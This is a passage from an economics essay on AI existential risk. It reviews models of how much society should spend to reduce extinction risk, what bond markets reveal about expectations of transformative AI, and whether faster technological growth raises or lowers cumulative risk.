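Thorstad then makes the assumptions more favourable to safety work. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century at a background risk of 20 percent, and 50 times as much at 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 times and about 50,000 times as much. Even a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a background risk of 20 percent. His main exception is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that today's high risk will fall to a very low level within a few centuries and stay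 there.

The argument is strong against astronomical claims about the value of reducing risk, but weak against ordinary ones. Eight billion people living for a century adds up to 800 billion years of life, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 80 billion years, which would justify a great deal of spending. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad reasonably suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

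The same reasoning applies to Jones's gamble, because a constant background risk works like a discount rate. Take a planner with γ = 2 who has no impatience, counts everyone and expects a stable population. For 10 percent growth, this planner would accept a one-time risk of about 1 in 17,500 if the background risk is 0.1 percent per century, and 1.1 percent if it is 20 percent per century. People who think the world is very dangerous even without AI should therefore be more willing to gamble on AI, unless AI makes the other dangers worse. If AI reduced those dangers, the case for the gamble would be stronger still, because that benefit is also measured in the same units as the harm from extinction. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside.

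### What interest rates reveal about expected extinction

Savers also have to decide how much the future is worth, and their decisions affect interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates should therefore reflect whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to become much richer or to die soon. Either belief should raise the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

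In the simplest version, with no uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + λ + γ · g,

where λ is the hazard of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. With log utility and an impatience of 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. An extinction hazard of 10 percent a year would add ten percentage points. In the forum post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly wrong about it.

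Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. On average, a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. But expected growth accounted for no more than about a quarter of the differences in real rates, and usually much less. The evidence on death is less direct. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the argument, but it also means that an AI that people expected to lengthen their lives would push interest rates down.

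Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, showed that expecting extinction and expecting limitless wealth have the same effect on bond prices, because an extra dollar would be worth nothing in either case. Interest rates therefore cannot show which outcome investors expect. They also do not show how much future generations should count, because people who have not been born cannot buy bonds.

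In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bond yields in the weeks around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although they should have risen if each release made transformative AI seem closer. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus bringing forward their expected date for general AI. Within 15 trading days either side of those 17 releases, the falls are very unlikely to be due to chance, but over 30 trading days either side of all 30 releases, the evidence is too noisy to rule out chance.

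If the simple theory is right, investors reacted to each release by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of extinction or limitless wealth. With γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of one of those extreme outcomes by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Both totals are hard to believe, because the first would cancel most of America's usual growth and the second would require investors to have put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at nearly 3 percent before ChatGPT appeared.

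Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. One is that AI makes some people much richer than others. In a model by Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero. This can happen if shareholders receive the gains while buyers of safe bonds expect to lose income. Ricardo Caballero suggests instead that AI enriches wealthy households, which save a large share of what they gain.

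A third explanation, which Hanno Lustig proposes with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes American government debt safer because it raises tax revenue far more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if markets fully took this into account. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which is evidence against this explanation. It isn't decisive, because much of the effect that Lustig, Kung and Paron predict comes from lower inflation and other changes that don't involve default. But lower inflation cannot explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

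Other evidence also fits poorly with the idea that investors have become gloomier about growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that expected growth is high but very uncertain. Uncertainty could lower interest rates by making people save as a precaution, though Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in bond yields.

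Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An explanation that treats all AI progress alike cannot account for both movements.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out a deeper problem with the theory, which is that economic growth can take different forms. How much people save depends on how much they expect to value an extra dollar later. If AI keeps inventing new products worth buying, as in Trammell's work, people may want to save for them however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept this and add that growth would not raise interest rates if people cared only about their consumption relative to everyone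 else's.

In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise interest rates, so the fall in yields is better evidence about fear of extinction than about hopes for growth. It suggests that new AI models did not make investors much more afraid of dying soon, although a small increase in fear could have been outweighed by a larger effect from inequality or government finances.

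## How much to spend on reducing the risk

The planners described so far can only accept an AI along with its danger or refuse it. In his 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI, and asks what share of its income society should spend on making the AI safer.

Charles Jones starts from the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's American GDP per head (about $86,000). If the danger lies 10 or 20 years ahead, spreading the payment over that time would take 5 to 10 percent of people's income a year. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the money removes the whole risk.

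Jones also points to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of people. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back on economic activity. In the same proportion, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. But 0.3 percent is the death rate after people took precautions, so it doesn't show how much the 4 percent reduced the risk. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks 4 percent was the ideal amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44 percent.

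Two economists who commented on the paper also doubted the comparison with Covid, for different reasons. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home primarily protected themselves and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first, whereas nobody can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to themselves. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is unclear what investing in AI safety would involve.

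### Three factors that set the share

Jones's model has one representative person with an income of y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V.

An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c), the utility it would have brought as consumption. In return it lowers the risk of losing V. The best level of spending is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal:

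u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

s/(1 − s) = η · δ(x) · βV/(u′(c) · c).

The first factor, η, is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries a low value for each. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1 percent and the rest of a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the product is 0.018, so the share to spend is about 1.8 percent.

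To go further, the model needs a formula for how risk responds to money. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the part of it that spending can remove. The first dollars reduce the risk most, and α controls how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on reducing it.

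In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. He sets γ to 2 and assumes the danger arrives after ten years. The representative person is 40 years old now and will have 30 years left to live when it arrives. After discounting, those 30 years are worth about 120 years of consumption.

### Jones's results

In the baseline case, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only half as large, the best share is 8.3 percent. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5 percent.

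Jones does not know the true values, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the part of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Allowing initial risks of up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent of GDP.

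The best share falls if spending is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2 percent, because each dollar reduces the risk only slightly. If it would remove 80 percent, the best share is 12.5 percent, because spending at that rate already removes 87 percent of the removable risk, leaving little for further spending to remove.

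Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition approximately as

ξ · T · WTP < 1,

where WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline WTP is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, which is well above 1. If the risk were a fifth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best share would be zero.

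### Counting the cost of ten years

These results are inconsistent with the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would cost each American about $13,600 a year, or $136,000 over the decade, to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $33,000 to each person.

The reason seems to be a mismatch of units. In the condition above, T appears because ten years of spending reduce the risk ten times as much as one year does. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, and the condition includes only one year's cost. The full model has the same mismatch. A period lasts ten years, so a person who gives up a tenth of one period's income gives up a year's income. Jones values the rest of a life at about 120 years of consumption but then treats it as 120 periods, when it should be about 12.

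With the cost counted in full, the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. The exact formula gives 0.42, so the first dollar spent on safety brings only 42 cents of benefit, and the best share to spend at the baseline is zero. The last column of the table shows the results of the same correction in other cases.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP a year, as Jones reports it | Best share with ten years' cost counted |
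|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1 percent risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5 percent risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2 percent risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 percent risk, with modest altruism | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 percent risk | Not reported | 8.3% |
| 10 percent risk | Not reported | 15.8% |

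The formula uses only the product of risk and the value of life, so overstating either by a factor of ten has the same effect. Jones's 15.8 percent spending share is therefore right for a 10 percent risk, and his 8.3 percent share for a 5 percent risk. In the baseline, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. By a rough calculation, the best share would be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations with risks of up to 2 percent.

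The figures above come from the March 2025 version of the paper, and Jones presented the same ones in August 2025. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still gives the justified amount as 1 percent of GDP or more in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of about 8 percent.

With the correction, Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness no longer support his claim that large spending makes sense even at a cautious 1 percent risk and even for people who care only about themselves. Under those assumptions, large spending is justified only with some concern for future generations or a risk closer to the 5 and 10 percent that AI researchers give as their median answers. Somebody who accepts those answers should still favour spending on the scale that Jones describes.

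### What safety money buys

These results depend on ξ, which nobody has measured. Jones draws it uniformly from the range 0 to 99 percent, in effect admitting that he does not know its value. Other models also rely on unmeasured values. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, but that result depends on an assumed return to research.

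ξ is especially hard to guess because it is defined as the effect of spending about $31 trillion, and no one has experience of safety research on anything close to that scale. Present decisions depend on the effect of the next billion. In Jones's formula, a single number determines both how much the first dollars achieve and how soon the returns run out, so anyone who assumes that the last trillion would achieve little must also assume that the first billion would. At the baseline, $1.8 billion of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 5 million.

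Jones's curve does not allow for the possibility that a few cheap measures would be useful and that returns would then fall steeply. Suppose the first $10 billion would remove 1 percent of the removable risk. That would cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points and save 17,000 American lives on average, a benefit worth $170 billion. If returns then fell steeply, the best budget could be tens of billions of dollars a year, rather than zero or trillions.

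A simpler test avoids the curve. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering the risk of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 34,000 American lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $340 billion. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year, about $310 billion, is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about that much, even counting only American lives. A decade of such spending would have to lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point.

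It is unclear whether anyone could use this much money well. At $1 million each, $310 billion would employ 310,000 safety researchers, while Grace and colleagues contacted only about 18,500 people for their survey of AI researchers. In a discussion of Jones's paper under the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), one commenter asked what the model assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter also feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, since people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse. Jones's formula rules out this possibility because it assumes that more money always lowers the risk.

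A shortage of researchers may matter less as AI systems take over research tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Most of a safety budget could then go to computing power. But AI systems would be checking AI systems, and the returns would depend on how far people could trust the results.

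Society can also reduce the risk by giving up some of AI's benefits. Jones suggests developing AI more slowly or concentrating on narrow systems, such as those for medical research. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from the choice of how much AI to have. A delay could cost trillions of dollars in lost growth without requiring laboratories to hire more researchers, so the limits on what laboratories can absorb apply only to part of what Jones counts as spending.

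### What the world spends now

No one publishes a complete account of safety spending. The best guide to philanthropic spending is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

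Public grants for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can be very small. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, announced funding for four projects, each receiving $165,000 for a year, as part of an international coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute.

AI companies pay for safety work themselves, but outsiders can see little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a partial view of how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training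 does, so the share understates the effort that goes into safety.

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* gives projections for Anthropic in 2025 of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies costs of nearly $10 billion. Six percent of that is about $600 million. Costs have probably grown since, and the 6 percent applies only to research computing, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But even if all companies together spent ten times as much, the total would be $6 billion, about a fiftieth of $310 billion, which is 1 percent of American GDP.

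The philanthropic total for 2026 is about 0.006 percent of American GDP. Counting only American lives, it would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.9 million. That is a small reduction to expect if the risk is 1 percent or more and research can affect it at all. The case for increasing spending from its current level is therefore much stronger than the case for any of the large percentages in Jones's paper. Jones said in August 2025 that spending $100 billion a year was straightforward to justify. To be worthwhile, each year of that spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

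### Earlier arguments about catastrophe

Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change in his "dismal theorem" of 2009. The expected loss is infinite if the probability of a loss falls slowly enough as its size grows (a *fat tail*) and if utility drops without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that took this literally would give up almost everything to avoid even a remote catastrophe.

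Jones's model avoids this problem by limiting the loss. It gives death a utility of zero and values a life at $10 million, so a small enough risk justifies no spending. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh notes that Jones's result points in the same direction as the theorem but does not depend on it. The theorem's lesson about uncertainty still applies in a weaker form. Lashkari suggests that a planner who distrusts every estimate might prepare for the worst plausible one. If the worst plausible risk is 10 percent and Jones's other baseline values hold, that planner would spend 15.8 percent of GDP.

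Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 why societies should not judge such projects one at a time. Even if preventing each of several catastrophes would be worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. Each large project makes people poorer, so giving up money for the next one reduces their utility more. At γ = 2, someone who has already given up 15.8 percent of income values an extra dollar 41 percent more than before. A programme against engineered pandemics that was just worthwhile on its own would then no longer be worthwhile, unless it also made the AI programme more valuable. Jones mentions other catastrophes only as a possible adjustment to the discount factor. That adjustment accounts for the chance that something else kills people first, but not for the effect of paying for several projects. In later work, Martin and Pindyck found that the losses from catastrophes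 are much larger when one counts deaths as well as lost consumption.

Philosophers have also argued that self-interest is enough. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that the usual appeal to the vast number of future people goes too far, since it would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from people now alive. Democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values the lives of present citizens in the usual way, already supports much more spending than governments now undertake. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that even improbable catastrophes justify very large investments in safety.

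In the corrected version of Jones's model, this argument justifies government spending on measures that cost less than about $340 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point they take off the risk. Only concern for future generations could justify measures that cost more.

### Survival as a public good

Governments spend little on safety work, even though some of it may be worth far more than it costs. Leigh explains this by treating survival as a *global public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. When one country pays to lower the risk of extinction, every country is safer, so each government has a reason to wait for others to pay.

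The effect is largest for small countries. A programme that lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average worldwide, but only 500 of them in a country of 5 million people. At $10 million a life, that country would pay at most $5 billion for the programme, even though the world should be willing to pay far more.

In Leigh's account, future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or pay present people to be careful. Similarly, companies keep much of the profit from a more capable AI, while the benefits of making it safer go largely to others, including their rivals.

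Free-riding cannot fully explain the US case, however. It accounts for a government that ignores the 96 percent of people who live elsewhere, but the $340 billion above already excludes them. Leigh's other reasons fit better. Governments can plan fire brigades because they know from long records that the chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300 a year, but they have no such records for extinction. Politicians also get little credit for prevention, because voters can see them respond to a crisis but can't see a crisis that was averted.

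Chevalier tests how much governments will pay to reduce a shared risk by looking at asteroids, which, like AI, threaten many countries at once. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that included deflecting a harmless asteroid in 2022, and that this lowered the chance of an asteroid killing the whole American population within ten years by 12 in a million, saving about 4,000 lives on average. That works out at about $750,000 a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would allow. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

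Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may be unable to judge such small probabilities. The $750,000 is weak evidence for the first explanation because it is an average cost, and a low average may only mean that the programme was good value. To find the most Americans would pay, we would need to know the price of the next safety measure that Congress refused. Opinion polling is also evidence against the first explanation, since in 2023 only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

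The risk from AI is harder for governments to handle than the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can track a particular asteroid and calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, but voters have no comparable way to check whether their government is spending enough on AI safety. Slowing AI also means giving up income, which tempts other countries to keep developing it. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had maintained funding for planetary defence in the 2026 budget and cut funding for AI risk.

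## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

A society could try to lower the risk by slowing technology down instead of paying for safety. In Jones's stopping model, this works completely because the danger ends when the planner switches the AI off. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner object that the world already contains dangerous technologies, so halting progress is also risky. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, they ask what pace of progress gives humanity the best chance of surviving indefinitely.

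The effect of faster growth on total risk depends on the source of the danger. *State risk* builds up for as long as a given level of technology exists. A nuclear war, for example, could begin in any year in which countries have nuclear weapons. *Step risk*, also called transition risk, builds up each time technology advances, however long the advance takes. In a January 2025 presentation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom and applies it to AI companies. A model already in use poses state risk because it could act against its developers' intentions in any month, while training a stronger model poses step risk because nobody yet knows what the result will be.

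If a stage of technology carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and lasts 50 years, the total chance of catastrophe is about 39 percent. If humanity gets through the stage in 25 years, the total falls to about 22 percent. But if the danger comes from ten experiments, each with a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 26 percent whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred.

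A society that stops after five of the ten experiments has faced a 14 percent risk of catastrophe and faces no more. If it instead stops halfway through the dangerous stage, the 1 percent hazard continues forever, so catastrophe is eventually certain, with a 63 percent chance over the next century.

### Adding up risk by technology instead of time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone and leave out any policy response. The hazard λ depends only on the level of technology, A, which includes both dangerous inventions and protective ones. The usual way to find the cumulative risk H is to add up the hazard year by year. They add it up over levels of technology instead:

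H = ∫ λ(A(t)) dt = ∫ λ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, or how much A rises in a year, so 1/Ȧ is the time technology takes to rise by one unit. Each level of technology contributes its hazard multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level. Faster progress shortens that time and leaves the hazard at each level unchanged.

Speeding up can therefore only lower the total risk or leave it the same. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, doubling the speed of progress for one year packs two years of progress into one and removes about 0.1 percentage points of cumulative risk. This holds even if progress leads into a more dangerous period, because humanity would have had to pass through that period anyway. People living through the acceleration would see the yearly risk rise faster than before and might conclude that speeding up was a mistake, even though it had not raised the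 total.

A lasting acceleration can even make it possible to survive indefinitely where it was impossible before. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves each time technology doubles. If technology rises by a constant amount each year and doubles in the first 50 years, the hazard falls so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology instead follows the square of that path, the cumulative risk levels off at 0.5, which gives a 61 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

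Returning to an earlier level of technology doesn't lower total risk either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the development of biotechnology again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

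This argument's weakness is that it needs the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth, so faster growth only brings it forward. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology. If technology grows by 2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50 percent after 135 years. With 4 percent growth it takes 84 years, and with no growth it takes 693. All three cases are equally bad by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's measure, because none allows permanent survival. A planner who discounts the future, or who cares only about the next few generations, would much prefer no growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can justify slowing down, which reverses the common assumption that people who care most about the distant future should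 be the most cautious about technology.

### Why richer people buy more safety

Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. In the simplest version of its model, each new idea raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. If γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1, the planner eventually stops developing technology, for the same reason as in Jones's later model of AI. Jones also lets researchers choose between inventions that raise consumption and inventions that save lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the result as a "pivot to safety", in which a richer society accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival.

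Aschenbrenner's drafts of 2019 and 2020 applied this choice to human extinction. In these drafts, a larger economy is more dangerous, but a richer society also moves more of its researchers into safety, so the yearly risk rises and then falls. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth brings the decline forward and so lowers total risk. Aschenbrenner's early draft also included a bleaker case, in which catastrophe may be impossible to avoid because risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

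After Trammell joined the project, the two authors replaced the choice between kinds of research with a simpler choice about consumption, tied the hazard to technology instead of the size of the economy, and added step risk. The model and numbers below come from the December 2024 version. Technology grows at a constant rate, and its level A is also the most that people could consume. The planner allows them to consume a share x of it, so

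C = A · x.

The rest goes to safety, either through direct spending or through bans on profitable but dangerous activities. In slightly changed notation, the hazard is

λ = k · A^a · x^b,

where k, a and b are positive constants. More technology raises the hazard and more sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that b is greater than both a and 1. In their simulation a = 1 and b = 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same. But if people use all the extra capacity for safety, x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter, and the net effect is to halve it. Since b is always greater than a, a society can always become safer without becoming poorer.

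How much will the planner give up? Giving up another 1 percent of consumption costs one hundredth of a year's consumption every year. In return it lowers the hazard by b percent. If the whole future is worth V years of present consumption, the gain is b percent of λV, and the planner keeps cutting consumption until the cost equals the gain:

λ = 1/(b · V).

While the hazard is below this level, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises with technology. In the simulation, the turning point comes when the future is worth about 280 years of consumption and the hazard is about 0.18 percent a year. After that, the hazard falls in inverse proportion as V rises. This rise and fall is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern economists have proposed for pollution, in which countries pollute more and then less as they grow richer.

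Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on how fast V rises, and this depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, the utility of the future approaches a ceiling, while 1 percent of consumption brings less and less utility. V therefore grows exponentially and the hazard falls exponentially. Cumulative risk is finite, so survival is possible.
- If γ is exactly 1, V grows only in proportion to time. With the simulation's other values, the hazard after t years approaches 1/t. It keeps falling, but too slowly, and catastrophe is eventually certain.
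- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. At γ = 0.5, that level is 0.5 percent a year, which means an expected 200 years until catastrophe.

In the last case, growth can shorten how long humanity survives. A society that stopped at the simulation's starting level of technology would face a hazard of 0.024 percent a year and could expect to last about 4,200 years.

The condition γ > 1 therefore matters as much here as it did for Jones's gamble, and the evidence for it is no stronger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in macroeconomics, but Elminejad and colleagues' corrected average for economics was about 1, which is the boundary. V also rises only if the value of a statistical life grows by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption, and part of the range that Trammell and Jones cite, 0.7 to 1.5 percent, is below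 that. Optimism about growth requires a fairly high γ, which in Jones's model is also the reason to refuse a risky AI. These conclusions are compatible because people with a high γ gain little from extra consumption in both models, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner uses the gains from growth mainly to buy safety.

### A slow decline

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The yearly risk of catastrophe reaches about 0.1 percent today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

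Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, but the hazard still falls slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The sacrifices also seem extreme by the standards of present politics.

In the long run, the ratio of actual to potential consumption falls by 1.2 percent a year. After a century at that rate, society would be giving up about 70 percent of what it could consume. Actual consumption still grows, but by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

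This bears on the "time of perils" hypothesis that today's high risk is temporary, versions of which Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord defended. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to believe it. He considered Aschenbrenner's draft as one such reason and rejected it. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, explains that the draft ties risk to consumption, but technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, such as engineered pandemics and AI. Consuming less does little to remove risks that come from knowing how to make dangerous technology.

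Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model is robust to this criticism. They are right that technology now raises the hazard directly. But because x = C/A, the hazard can also be written as

λ = k · A^(a−b) · C^b,

and since b is greater than a, more technology lowers the hazard if consumption stays the same. The new model still lets people buy their way out of any danger by consuming less than they could. Someone who believes that a single laboratory could build a lethal virus or AI, however much everyone else spends on protection, has no reason to accept that assumption.

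In the simulation, risk also falls too slowly to support Thorstad's opponents, whose argument requires a very low risk within a few centuries. Five centuries after the peak, the risk is still about 2 percent per century.

If technology improves forever but at a slowing percentage rate, the hazard may fall too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With the simulation's values, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for catastrophe to be avoidable, so improvements of the same size each year would make catastrophe certain.

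### When speed itself is dangerous

Step risk limits the case for acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of progress to the hazard:

λ = k · A^a · Ȧ^ζ · x^b.

The exponent ζ measures how sharply the hazard rises with speed. If ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time, so total risk doesn't change. This is true of the ten experiments above and of the models in Jones (2016) and Jones (2024), where stopping is perfectly safe. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each, and faster progress raises total risk.

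The table combines state risk with the risk from the ten experiments, which totals 26 percent when the stage lasts 50 years. In the last two columns, ζ = 2, so crossing the stage twice as fast doubles the cumulative risk from the experiments.

| Years to cross the stage | 1% yearly hazard, speed doesn't affect step risk | 1% yearly hazard, speed raises step risk | 0.1% yearly hazard, speed raises step risk |
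|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43% | 58% | 47% |
| 50 | 55% | 55% | 30% |
| 100 | 73% | 68% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 87% | 24% |

In the first case, a faster crossing is always safer. In the second, the safest crossing takes 39 years, and in the third, about 123 years. A society that now expects to take 50 years should therefore speed up a little in the second case and slow down a lot in the third.

The newest version of the paper, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is ["typically positive and may easily be high"](Trammell and Aschenbrenner).

 

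Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that below the safest rate of progress, speeding up improves both consumption and the chance of survival. Above that rate, speeding up still raises consumption but makes survival less likely. If step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

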